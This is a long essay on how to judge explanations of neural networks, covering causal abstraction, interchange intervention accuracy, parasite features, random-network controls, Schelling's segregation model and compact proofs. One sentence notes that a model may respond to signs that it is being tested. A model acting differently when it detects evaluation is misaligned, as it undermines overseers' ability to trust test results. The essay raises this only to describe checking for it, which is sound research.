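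Researchers have to decide whether a circuit should include parts that affect other parts but not the output. Mueller examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists that an earlier team had found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One feature promoted the next number, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature, because the team's method had kept only parts that changed the final output. Mueller reran the method to explain that feature's activation instead of the final output. He found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then into features for increasing sequences.

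He also found features for numbered citations, which may have appeared only because the text sample contained many such citations. Including every local cause would make a circuit too large to read, so he recommends using more varied text and testing on held-out data. His circuit can be used to answer what-if questions about how the feature becomes active, whereas the original is for questions about which number comes next.

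### Several explanations with perfect scores

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* presented causal abstraction as a method that determines how a network "does, in fact, achieve its behavior". Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute "exclusive or", and two different algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent on it, which counts against this claim. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether the inputs are not both on, and requires both checks to succeed. The other checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is on, and requires either check to succeed.

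In the larger set of experiments, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

Some of these explanations may be compatible, though. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even when both describe the same algorithm in different units, but a network with redundant parts might run it in both places. A network could also compute the intermediate steps of two algorithms, but presenting either algorithm as a complete explanation would then be misleading. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests a stricter test, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

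The paper also considers the pragmatic reply that several valid explanations do no harm if each lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network agreed on every what-if question about its internals, no intervention could distinguish them.

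Two explanations that both have an IIA of 100 percent may still disagree, because each score covers only changes to the parts of the network that the explanation mentions. A researcher can look for a disagreement by changing the units that one explanation uses and the other ignores. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a causal model and a network under corresponding interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is. The mapping has to specify those locations, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one mapping can fit the same network and causal model.

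### How much work the mapping does

In a large network, a variable rarely has its own unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this by rotating the space of activations, so that each new coordinate mixes many units. The method, distributed alignment search, swaps some of these coordinates between two runs and then rotates back. It trains the rotation to make the network's outputs after each swap match the causal model's predictions, which is the same criterion used to test the explanation.

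Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. They proved that under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, with perfect IIA. Their assumptions are these:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs leave different activations in every layer.
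- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input, so the mapping can compute everything the algorithm would compute from that input. After a swap, the mapping can set the activations to a pattern that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm itself, and the result is not evidence about how the network does the task.

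In practice, IIA could be high even when the network couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family and sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But with a flexible enough mapping, IIA was 100 percent for models of every size before training, when their weights were random. On a task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, IIA was over 80 percent for a small network with random weights.

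Rotations gave more believable results. For the largest model, IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. But with some rotations, IIA exceeded the model's accuracy, so those rotations too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that networks seem to store some information in ways that no rotation can isolate, but that a mapping flexible enough to isolate it may find an algorithm the network doesn't implement. They advise using linear mappings if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing the mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

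Testing the mappings on new inputs is a useful check. The flexible mappings did well on new sentences when the names had appeared in training, but IIA was low when the names were new. A real mechanism for tracking the order of names should work for any names the model can handle.

Restricting the mapping doesn't remove the problem altogether. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an imaginary language model. The model has an extra unit, d, that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. No later part of the model uses d. Another coordinate, s, makes the next verb singular when s is negative and plural when it is positive.

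Suppose s is −0.2 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so the verb is singular in both. A rotation by 45 degrees produces the coordinate (d + s)/√2. Swapping this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's raises it by √2, and rotating back adds 1 to both d and s. This brings s to 0.8, which makes the verb plural. The subject's gender then appears to control the verb's number, although it has no such effect in the unaltered model. Sutter and colleagues call such a coordinate a parasite feature, because it links a direction that separates the inputs (d) to an unrelated direction that steers the output (s).

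A parasite feature can also resemble something plausible, unlike an explanation on which women take plural verbs. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers uses a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64 = 91, there is a carry because the units add up to more than 9. Replacing the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one, and replacing its value changed the answers as predicted.

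The model's accuracy hardly seemed to depend on the two dimensions that the mapping had found. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The corresponding directions could line up for subject-verb number agreement, a feature that the researchers considered genuine. The same kind of mapping could even make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10.

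The ablation isn't conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, language models can compensate for missing parts. A carry feature that the model does use could therefore appear unused. The geometric evidence strengthens the case because it doesn't depend on ablation.

A parasite feature lets us correctly predict one counterfactual, which is what the model will output after the swap. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute in which this kind of prediction was used as a defence. One team argued in 2023 that swaps can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The reply was partly that the resulting explanations were still useful because they let people predict and manipulate the model. That defence is adequate for someone who only plans to perform the swap, but not for someone who wants to know what the model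 does without intervention or what would happen if the supposed feature were missing.

### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some of them seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false discoveries when researchers apply them to networks with random weights. In the paper's example, a simple classifier read the activations of a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights and could tell positive from negative film reviews with better than chance accuracy.

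They propose using random networks as a control. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies of it with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the estimated probability of getting such a score from random weights is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5 percent, so the result misses the usual 5 percent threshold if even one copy matches the trained network.

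Only some of the findings held up under the control. Every layer of the trained BERT did better than chance at classifying film reviews, but none did significantly better than the random copies. At identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. In a third experiment, on predicting where a place is from its name, the last layers of another model clearly did better than copies with random layers.

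These classifiers read activations but don't change them. For methods that intervene, the paper relies on the earlier results about "exclusive or" networks and unrestricted mappings. A random network's activations still carry information about which words were in a review. A classifier can use that information to detect praise, even though the network itself hasn't learned to use it.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call passing this control a very low bar. It can't rule out a parasite feature, because the directions it links may exist only in the trained network. They also want researchers to specify which causal questions an explanation should answer, how much weight each question has, which explanations are admissible and how to measure errors. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest expected error. If several are tied, researchers should report all of them or state how uncertain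 the choice is. This proposal resembles Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's weighted range of what-if questions, with a measure of error added.

Benchmarks offer another kind of control if researchers know the right answers. But as the case of the carry variable shows, a benchmark that ranked methods by IIA alone would score a method highly for finding a parasite feature. Khan and colleagues' annotated circuits let researchers check a method against something other than its own intervention scores, although success on partly artificial circuits may not transfer to ordinary networks.

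### States the network never reaches

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention shifted activations away from normal, and proved that enough patching must cause such shifts in some simple settings.

Patching can create combinations of activations that no input produces. For example, two units might have activations that, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance of 1 from zero. If one run gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), patching the second unit from the second run into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is at a distance of about 1.27. Averages can have the same problem. Mueller mentions activations that always lie on a circle, where the average is the centre, which no input produces.

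Avoiding all unusual states would rule out most informative interventions. Patching h1 to 0 in the toy run a=1, b=1, c=0 produces a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, with a and b both on but h1 at 0. But the output step uses only h1 and h2, which are both 0, just as they are when all the inputs are off. The patch therefore tests that step on values it also receives in ordinary runs.

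Setting h1 to −1 is different, because the maximum in its formula keeps it at 0 or above. If c alone is on, h2 is 1, so h1 + h2 becomes 0 and the output turns off. A researcher might conclude that h1 can cancel the effect of c, which is true only in a state that no input produces. Lindsey and colleagues' swaps of state features may have the same problem, since they set features to negative multiples of their normal values.

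Whether such answers count depends on what the explanation is for. Woodward's definition allows them, since an intervention need not be something that ordinarily happens. Someone who wants to know how the toy network handles its eight inputs can ignore what happens when h1 is −1. But engineers sometimes control a language model by adding numbers to its activations, which may put it in states that no text would produce, so what-if questions about those states matter to them in practice. It makes sense to report results for ordinary and unusual states separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

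Researchers then need a way to tell harmless unusual states from harmful ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training, records a component's activations in normal runs and measures how far a patched activation lies from their average. It flags the patched activation if that distance is more than twice the usual variation. It labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect that the researcher is trying to explain, and "pernicious" otherwise.

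Both cutoffs can mislead. If a component has 100 independent coordinates that follow a normal distribution, an ordinary activation is typically about 10 units from the average by this formula, so a cutoff of 2 would flag almost everything. A large effect doesn't show that the state activated a spurious pathway, because patching a real cause should also have a large effect. An ordinary-looking state doesn't guarantee a sound result either. *Parasite Features* points out that a swap can produce activations that the model reaches naturally, but with other inputs.

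### A perfect score without a usable explanation

Any network is a perfect causal model of itself. If an explanation has one variable for every unit and maps each variable to its own unit, every matching change gives the same output, so IIA is 100 percent. For a large language model, this explanation is as hard to use as a list of the weights. Causal scrubbing doesn't penalise it either, because an explanation that treats everything as relevant permits no replacements that could hurt the network's performance.

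The difficulty can also lie in the mapping. Sutter and colleagues' algorithm for names needs only one intermediate variable, and a person can learn it in a minute. But the mapping that fitted it to random models was an eight-layer network. A reader who knows the algorithm can predict the effect of swapping the variable, but not the effect of changing a particular unit. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a faster way of finding where to intervene, states a similar limit. Its results specify how to change a variable in the network, but not how to translate activations into the variable's values.

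High accuracy on well-chosen swaps is good evidence that a claim about a network's internals correctly predicts the effects of changes, at least for the kinds of change tested. Only a test with readers can show whether people can work out those predictions from the claim.

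## How neural networks differ from the cases in social science

Philosophers developed many of the criteria for good explanations with social science in mind. Ylikoski developed his account of contrast partly to clarify how sociologists use scientists' interests to explain what scientists do. Such explanations had been controversial for 25 years, and people disagreed about both what kind of explanation they were and whether they were legitimate. A neural network has no career or social position, and researchers can experiment on it in ways that sociologists can't experiment on people, so the same criteria may be easier or harder to apply to it.

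Social scientists also study how people explain things to each other. Miller's 2019 review collected evidence that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, pick out a few causes from many, and adapt explanations to their listeners. These findings describe the person receiving an explanation, so they matter equally whether the explanation is about a city or a neural network, and the differences between the two cases lie in what is being explained.

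### Schelling's segregated city

In 1969 and 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling published models of how a city could become segregated even if nobody wanted it to be. *Fifty years after the Schelling's Models of Segregation* (Ubarevičienė, van Ham and Tammaru, 2024) describes the rules of his checkerboard version. People from two groups occupy random squares, leaving 25 to 30 percent empty. Anyone whose eight surrounding squares hold more people from the other group than from their own moves to the nearest empty square where this isn't so. The moves continue until everyone is satisfied.

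Suppose Ann has three neighbours from her own group and five from the other, so she moves. Her neighbour Ben, from the same group, had four neighbours from each. Her departure leaves him with three from his own group and four from the other, so he moves too. Ann's arrival may also leave someone near her new home outnumbered. The groups end up in largely separate areas, although everyone would have been content with an even mix.

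Schelling's model can be used to work out what would happen if people wanted more or fewer neighbours like themselves. According to *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics* (2009), Schelling's patterns became segregated when people wanted more than a third of their neighbours to be like them. But stronger preferences don't always lead to more segregation. American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* describes simulations in which people want such a high share of similar neighbours that they keep moving without ever finding a satisfactory place, and the groups stay mixed.

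The model explains why the city is segregated rather than mixed, but not why one group lives in the north rather than the south, because that depends on the random starting positions. Explaining a finer contrast, such as why 80 percent of people's neighbours are like them rather than 65 percent, requires more information about how people move.

Yu and Jin (2025), in *Extending Schelling’s segregation model from self orientation to social orientation*, kept the threshold at one half but changed how people chose a new home. Under one rule, people avoided any square where their arrival would make a satisfied neighbour dissatisfied. Everyone still ended up satisfied, but with less segregation and fewer moves. *Mobility constraints in segregation models* (2023) also reports less segregation when people's movement is limited. An explanation that cites only people's preferences therefore relies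 on a background condition about how they choose where to move.

### What supports the what-if claims

Most of these results show what would happen in a simulation rather than in a real city. *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues, 2015) tested some of them on 399 students in 20 Swedish school classes. Each student used a tablet to move a coloured figure around a six-by-six grid on a shared screen. The students played four games, each with a different scoring rule, for up to two minutes.

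| Game | What scored well | Simulation | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Neighbours of one's own colour | Segregated | Slightly more segregated |
| Diverse | A mixed neighbourhood | Mixed | Mixed |
| Same and Diverse | A mix, but own colour was better than the other colour | Segregated | Mostly mixed |
| Same or Different | Neighbours all of one colour, either one | Less segregated than the students | More segregated, with lower scores |

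The simulation was roughly right about two games and wrong about two. Its figures moved only when moving improved their score, but the students moved whenever their score was less than perfect and seemed to pick their new positions at random. When Tsvetkova and colleagues made the simulated figures move this way too, the results matched the students' behaviour better.

The third game counts against a conclusion that earlier modellers drew from similar simulations, that a policy of teaching people to prefer integration might make them worse off. The evidence is weak, though, because moving house takes far more money and effort than moving a figure across a screen.

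Evidence from real cities is more relevant but harder to interpret. Ubarevičienė and colleagues found 1,100 publications on residential segregation that cite Schelling, and reviewed 60 influential ones that used real data. Most of the 60 supported a link between individual preferences and segregation, but many didn't or couldn't separate preferences from other causes, such as discrimination. For example, Black Americans may live apart from white Americans because they have difficulty moving into white neighbourhoods, even when they want to live there. Either preferences or discrimination could then explain the same pattern of moves, but the two explanations imply very different outcomes if discrimination stopped.

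Schelling treated organised discrimination and economic causes as separate mechanisms. An online note, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011) argue in *Understanding with theoretical models* that such a model can improve understanding even when it doesn't describe the actual cause, because it adds to the menu of possible explanations. Someone who knows the model won't infer from a segregated city that its residents must be intolerant, but they still need evidence about that city to choose among the explanations.

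### Rerunning a network and rerunning history

Historians can rarely run experiments. In 1964, Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have developed almost as well in the late nineteenth century without railroads, but nobody can remove the railroads and check. Seppälä (2012), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Explanation in Historiography*, reports that some historians reject such counterfactual claims altogether, and that Woodward doubted whether his own theory applied to history outside economic history. Seppälä defends them only when evidence about the actual world supports them.

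Neural network researchers can do much more than social scientists can. For example, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how researchers found units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curves, and traced their connections back to the input. The circuit spanned five layers and about 50,000 parameters. It combined simple patterns into lines and early curves, and then those into full curves.

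To rule out the possibility that the units were instead detecting particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves, and the units responded whatever the colour or fill. One researcher then followed the explanation to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and its responses to the same images were very similar to the original's. Schelling's checkerboard model also implements an explanation, but nobody can give it and a real city the same starting conditions and compare the results.

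Questions about training can be harder to answer. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* discusses face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The explanation was that the training data contained mostly light-skinned faces, and making the data more representative reduced the gap. That is good evidence, but obtaining it requires retraining. When a model costs too much to retrain, its developers can still rerun the finished model, but they are closer to the historian's position on questions about different training data.

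### Familiar categories and invented ones

Readers of Schelling's explanation already know what a neighbour is and what it means to move house, but these categories still need defining. In his checkerboard model, a neighbourhood is the eight squares around a person, so everyone has a different one. In another of his models, neighbourhoods have fixed borders, and everyone inside them shares one. Familiar words can even hide disagreement, as Ylikoski found with "interest", which sociologists and others use differently.

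In a neural network, even finding the categories to use in an explanation takes research. InceptionV1's designers specified its layers and units, but its curve circuit formed during training. CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Identifying the label as the important part of the picture doesn't explain why it outweighed the apple. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and knowing about these units makes the mistake much easier to predict.

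We have no everyday word for a category that includes both an object and its name. Some critics worry that other features of networks may be so unfamiliar that we lack any concept for them. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists often invent concepts, and that the curve researchers borrowed one from biology for recurring patterns of connection. This is a good reason to keep looking. But a reader who hasn't learned a new concept can't use an explanation that relies on it, so researchers may have to teach the concept before testing the explanation.

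### Changing societies and fixed weights

Schelling's model assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, which critics regard as one of its oversimplifications. Preferences, incomes and housing laws change, so an explanation that fits a city in one decade may fail in the next. If it does, sociologists can't easily tell whether it was wrong from the start or became wrong later.

A network's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can still repeat the curve experiments on exactly the same system. People who use a model through a company's website can't be sure of this, because the company may replace the model with a new version.

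Even when a network's weights are fixed, its inputs vary. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed CLIP's weakness for written labels, because it appears only with an unusual kind of picture. Someone studying a city can at least list many of the changes likely to matter, such as those in rents, incomes and the number of empty homes. No comparable list exists for pictures or prompts, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

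### Reasoning about models as if they were people

People commonly explain what others do by citing their beliefs and desires, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Readers can use it to answer questions that an explanation doesn't cover. For example, someone who knows that Schelling's residents move to find similar neighbours can guess that they would move less often if moving were expensive. Ylikoski thinks explanations by beliefs and desires fit the what-if account well, since a person with different beliefs or desires would have acted differently.

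But folk psychology is a poor guide to what groups do. In Schelling's model, people who would accept an even mix produce a segregated city. Tsvetkova and colleagues expected the students in their fourth game to form two single-colour areas, since this was the simplest way to get high scores. Four classes tried, but none succeeded, because a few students who went elsewhere were enough to spoil the pattern.

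Folk psychology can also mislead people about a single network. If someone explains CLIP's mistake about the labelled apple by saying that it "believed the label", a reader might expect a sharper picture to fix the mistake, because a person who believed such a label would probably change their mind after a closer look at the apple. The explanation about units that respond to written names suggests covering the label instead.

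Readers' intuitions about a model can mislead them. On the hardest questions in the experiment with 28 volunteers, people who saw no explanation predicted GPT-4's answers less accurately than they would have by guessing.

### Reactions to being studied

People can notice a pattern and try to change it. Tsvetkova and colleagues told the students that they were playing a game and didn't mention segregation, presumably because the students might have behaved differently had they known. But the students still discussed strategy during play and called out suggestions for where each colour should go. Three classes formed, or nearly formed, a checkerboard pattern, which also scored well in the fourth game. Schelling's simulated residents can't make such plans. A published explanation can also change behaviour on a larger scale. For instance, a city might abandon its integration policies because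 officials have read that segregation is inevitable.

Running a network does not by itself change its weights, so a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times without the earlier attempts affecting its answer. But if developers train a model to give explanations that people like, they change the model as well as its explanations, and earlier findings about it may no longer hold.

A model may also respond to signs in its input that it is being tested. A researcher can check for this by removing the signs and running the model again, but can't make a person forget that they are in an experiment.

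### Is the dependence causal or mathematical?

In a social explanation, what-if questions are about causes, but this is less clear for a neural network. When a network runs, each physical step on the chip causes the next. The network is also a mathematical function, though, and its output follows from its input mathematically rather than causally, as 4 follows from 2 + 2.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher favour the causal view. They describe the operations in a network that reads mammograms as causal processes and the signals between its layers as causal interactions. Buijsman disagrees. The same network can run on many machines, and if one malfunctions and gives a wrong output, we don't conclude that the network gives that output. He infers that explanations of the network are about an abstract object, not about any machine that runs it.

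What-if questions still make sense on his view. A change to a network meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention, except that those conditions mention causes. In the toy network, setting h1 to 0 overrides the effect of a and b on h1, leaves h2 unchanged, and can affect the output only through the sum h1 + h2.

On the mathematical view, it is hard to say which way an explanation should run, because equations can be solved in either direction and there are tools that calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output. "If the loan had been approved, the income would have been higher" can then seem as good as "if the income had been higher, the loan would have been approved". Buijsman's solution relies on the order of a network's instructions. The network processes the input before it produces the output, so changing the output by hand at the end leaves the input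 unchanged. He adds that this order can rest on cause and effect in the machines that run the network. The mathematical view then gets its direction from the causal one, and the two views lead to the same answers to ordinary questions about inputs and activations.

Some explanations have no such order. Suppose a test for a genetic disease has to meet three standards of fairness between women and men: it must flag the same share of each group, the same share of carriers in each group, and the same share of non-carriers. Let p be the share of carriers in a group, t the share of carriers whom the test flags, and f the share of non-carriers whom it flags. The share of the whole group that the test flags is

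pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f).

If t and f are the same for women and men but p is different, this share can be equal only when t = f. A test with t = f is useless because it flags carriers and non-carriers equally often. This explains why no useful test meets all three standards, though the explanation involves no order in time. It still answers a what-if question, because it shows that a useful test could meet all three if the disease were equally common in women and men. Buijsman concludes that the direction of an explanation has different sources in different cases.

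We don't need to settle this debate to use what-if criteria. Ylikoski accepts that mathematical explanations aren't causal, and he designed his account of causal explanation to work with several theories of causation. Knowles and Saatsi argue that mathematics helps people grasp information about physical dependence, so on their view we could treat a network's equations as a convenient description of what the chip does. Either way, we can check a reader's prediction by running the network. The debate matters more for questions about hardware, such as what would happen if a memory fault changed a weight during a run. We can use the mathematics to calculate what the altered network would output, but not to find out what would cause the fault.

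### Which criteria carry over

Contrastive questions have the same form in both fields. A social scientist might ask "Why is the city segregated rather than mixed?", and an interpretability researcher might ask "Why did the model answer 'Austin' rather than 'Sacramento'?" The contrast is easier to specify precisely for a language model, because the model gives every possible next token a separate score, whereas someone has to decide how mixed a city must be to count as mixed. Grouping tokens into answers that people care about still takes judgement.

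The factual accuracy of an explanation is much easier to check for neural networks than in social science. In Schelling's segregation model, residents become dissatisfied at a sharp threshold, but *Maximizing Utility or Avoiding Losses?* cites research in which gradual changes in satisfaction described people's choices better. Sociologists have to estimate the size of such an error from surveys and records, whereas researchers studying a neural network can compare a simplified account of it with its exact computation on as many inputs as they like.

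Non-sensitivity, meaning that an explanation still holds when conditions change, is easier to test for any particular change in a neural network than in a society, but harder to establish in general. An hour of computing may test more changes to a prompt than sociologists could study in a lifetime and still miss one that would make the explanation fail. Researchers therefore need to report how they chose the changes, as well as how many the explanation held under.

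For now, explanations of neural networks are probably harder to integrate with other theories, because interpretability researchers have fewer established ones to build on. Segregation researchers can connect preferences with established work on income and housing. One study they draw on suggests that sorting by race and income together may produce more racial segregation than sorting by either alone.

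Cognitive salience is the hardest criterion to carry over to neural networks. A description such as "the model wants to be helpful" is easy to reason with, but the conclusions may be wrong. An accurate description of a feature, on the other hand, may lead to no conclusions. In social science, familiarity is a rough guide to how useful an explanation will be, but for networks it is safer to test the predictions readers make from it.

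### Is biology the closer comparison?

Neural networks may be less unusual than they seem when compared only with the cases in social science. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems in the way biologists study organisms. Nobody designed the parts of an organism or of a trained network to be easy to identify. In both cases, researchers have to break the system down into functions, find which parts carry them out, and change those parts to see what happens. Biologists also invent categories as they go, and they can't understand a cell by attributing desires to it.

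On this view, the cases differ mostly in degree. Historians can't rerun events, social scientists can run small experiments, and biologists can intervene on living tissue but never restore an animal to exactly its earlier state. Network researchers have the best access. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers can know a network's weights and training data and run any experiment on it exactly. They can even build networks that are easier to study. Neuroscientists have none of these advantages with the brain, so their slow progress is only weak evidence that networks will be equally hard to understand.

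This argument is convincing for circuits and features. The curve study looks much more like physiology than like research on segregation, and the criteria don't require a social subject. But the comparison with biology is less useful for language models that explain themselves, because cells don't produce fluent reasons for what they do. Readers of a model's reasons will tend to rely on what they know about people, so research on human explanation remains relevant.

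The difficulties of social science also arise with neural networks when people are part of what needs explaining. Kästner and Crook accept that studying a network's internals won't be enough to predict everything that happens when people use it in a particular setting. They imagine an airport scanning for weapons with an image model that, like CLIP, can be fooled by written labels. If smugglers learned of this weakness, they would start using labels, and the scanner could miss far more weapons than before, although none of its weights had changed.

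## Other standards and where they rank explanations differently

Other standards for judging explanations depend less on what a reader can infer, and some don't consider the reader at all. We can see how one of them differs from the what-if standard by finding a pair of explanations that the two standards rank differently.

### Properties that make an explanation likely to be true

Ayonrinde and Jaburi built their framework of explanatory virtues to help researchers choose between rival explanations of a network. They count a property as a virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. An explanation must first be valid, which means that it describes the model itself, refers to real parts of it, traces causes step by step and makes testable predictions. The virtues then rank the valid explanations. They come from four sources:

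- Bayesian virtues concern probability. An explanation is accurate if it makes the observed data probable, and precise if it would rule out most other data. It also has a prior, which is how probable background knowledge makes it.
- Kuhnian virtues, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, add consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful explanation makes data probable that nobody had when they devised it.
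- Deutschian virtues, from the physicist David Deutsch, are falsifiability and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit makes it worse, where its score is the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity.
- The nomological virtue, from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's work on laws, is an appeal to general principles, in this case principles about neural networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide accuracy further, into how well an explanation accounts for each observation alone (descriptiveness) and how much it gains by accounting for them together (co-explanation). Suppose two units are each active half the time, and always together. An explanation in which both units read the same input gives "both active" a probability of 1/2. One in which the units are unrelated gives it 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The two explanations do equally well on each unit alone, but the one with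 a shared input gains log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit of co-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide precision in the same way, into power and unification.

Many of these virtues matter to someone answering what-if questions:

| Virtue | What it contributes to what-if answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, descriptiveness, co-explanation | Correct answers about cases already observed |
| Fruitfulness | Correct answers about new cases |
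| Precision, power, unification | Answers that rule out more alternatives |
| Falsifiability, consistency | Definite answers that don't contradict each other |
| Simplicity | Ease of use, in part |
| General principles | Answers about further questions, if the principle covers them |
| Prior probability, being hard to vary | Nothing directly |

The last row produces a disagreement. Suppose a researcher has seen only the toy network's four runs with c off. The rules "on when a and b are on" and "on when '(a and b) or c' is true" both fit all four. The longer rule is easy to vary, because deleting "or c" makes it simpler without making it less accurate on those runs, so this virtue favours the shorter rule. The what-if standard favours the longer rule because it is also right when c is on. The researcher would still be sensible to doubt "or c" before seeing evidence for it. Being hard to vary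 is a reason to believe an explanation that nobody has fully tested, whereas a what-if score depends on the test. Once the researcher runs the network with c on, fruitfulness also favours the longer rule.

The two standards agree that a complete record of a network's arithmetic is not a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation". They accept that it is valid, accurate and consistent, but fault it for compressing nothing and predicting nothing new.

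They also grade four research methods by how much each rewards the virtues. Clustering inputs gives a simple, testable summary of a network but doesn't identify causes. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy, but a feature can be active with little effect on the output, which leaves researchers free to add features without good reason. Work on circuits is strong on accuracy and testability but weak on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. They find compact proofs the most promising method, and it takes more of the virtues into account, but their assessment isn't independent, since Jaburi has co-written research that uses it.

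### Short proofs of good performance

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps prove that a network performs well. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less work.

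In the toy network, for example, it takes eight runs to prove that the output is on exactly when "(a and b) or c" is true. Someone who knows how the network works needs only four checks. Since h1 is never negative and h2 copies c, the output must be on whenever c is on, so one check covers those four inputs. When c is off, only the total a + b matters, and the other three checks cover its possible values of 0, 1 and 2.

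Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention weight as the number one lower, and copies whatever it attends to. They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and its bound is the accuracy it guarantees. They measured what a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour.

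| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use all of it | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Use all of it, with cruder bookkeeping | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof works because if a network of this design is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences built from them. This proof takes about four million times less work than running every sequence, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof takes a sixteenth of the work of the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. Neither of these two proofs both requires less work and gives a stronger guarantee than the other, so this standard also leaves some pairs unranked.

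The guarantees weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. Small errors can then add up in the proof even when they mostly cancel in the network. When they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

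A better match between explanation and network does tend to raise the guarantee. Many of the shorter proofs treated the attention pattern as varying in only one way. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee was usually higher for networks where this simplification was more accurate.

### Settling a dispute with proofs

Compact proofs have also helped with a dispute between two teams that explained the same networks differently. The networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. One team said in 2023 that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. The other proposed in 2024 that each unit sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets and treats all members of a set alike.

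Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual units correctly but had not worked out how the units combine. The explanation from Wu, Jaburi and colleagues adds a set of vectors that the matrices permute, and any unit that fits both earlier descriptions also fits this one.

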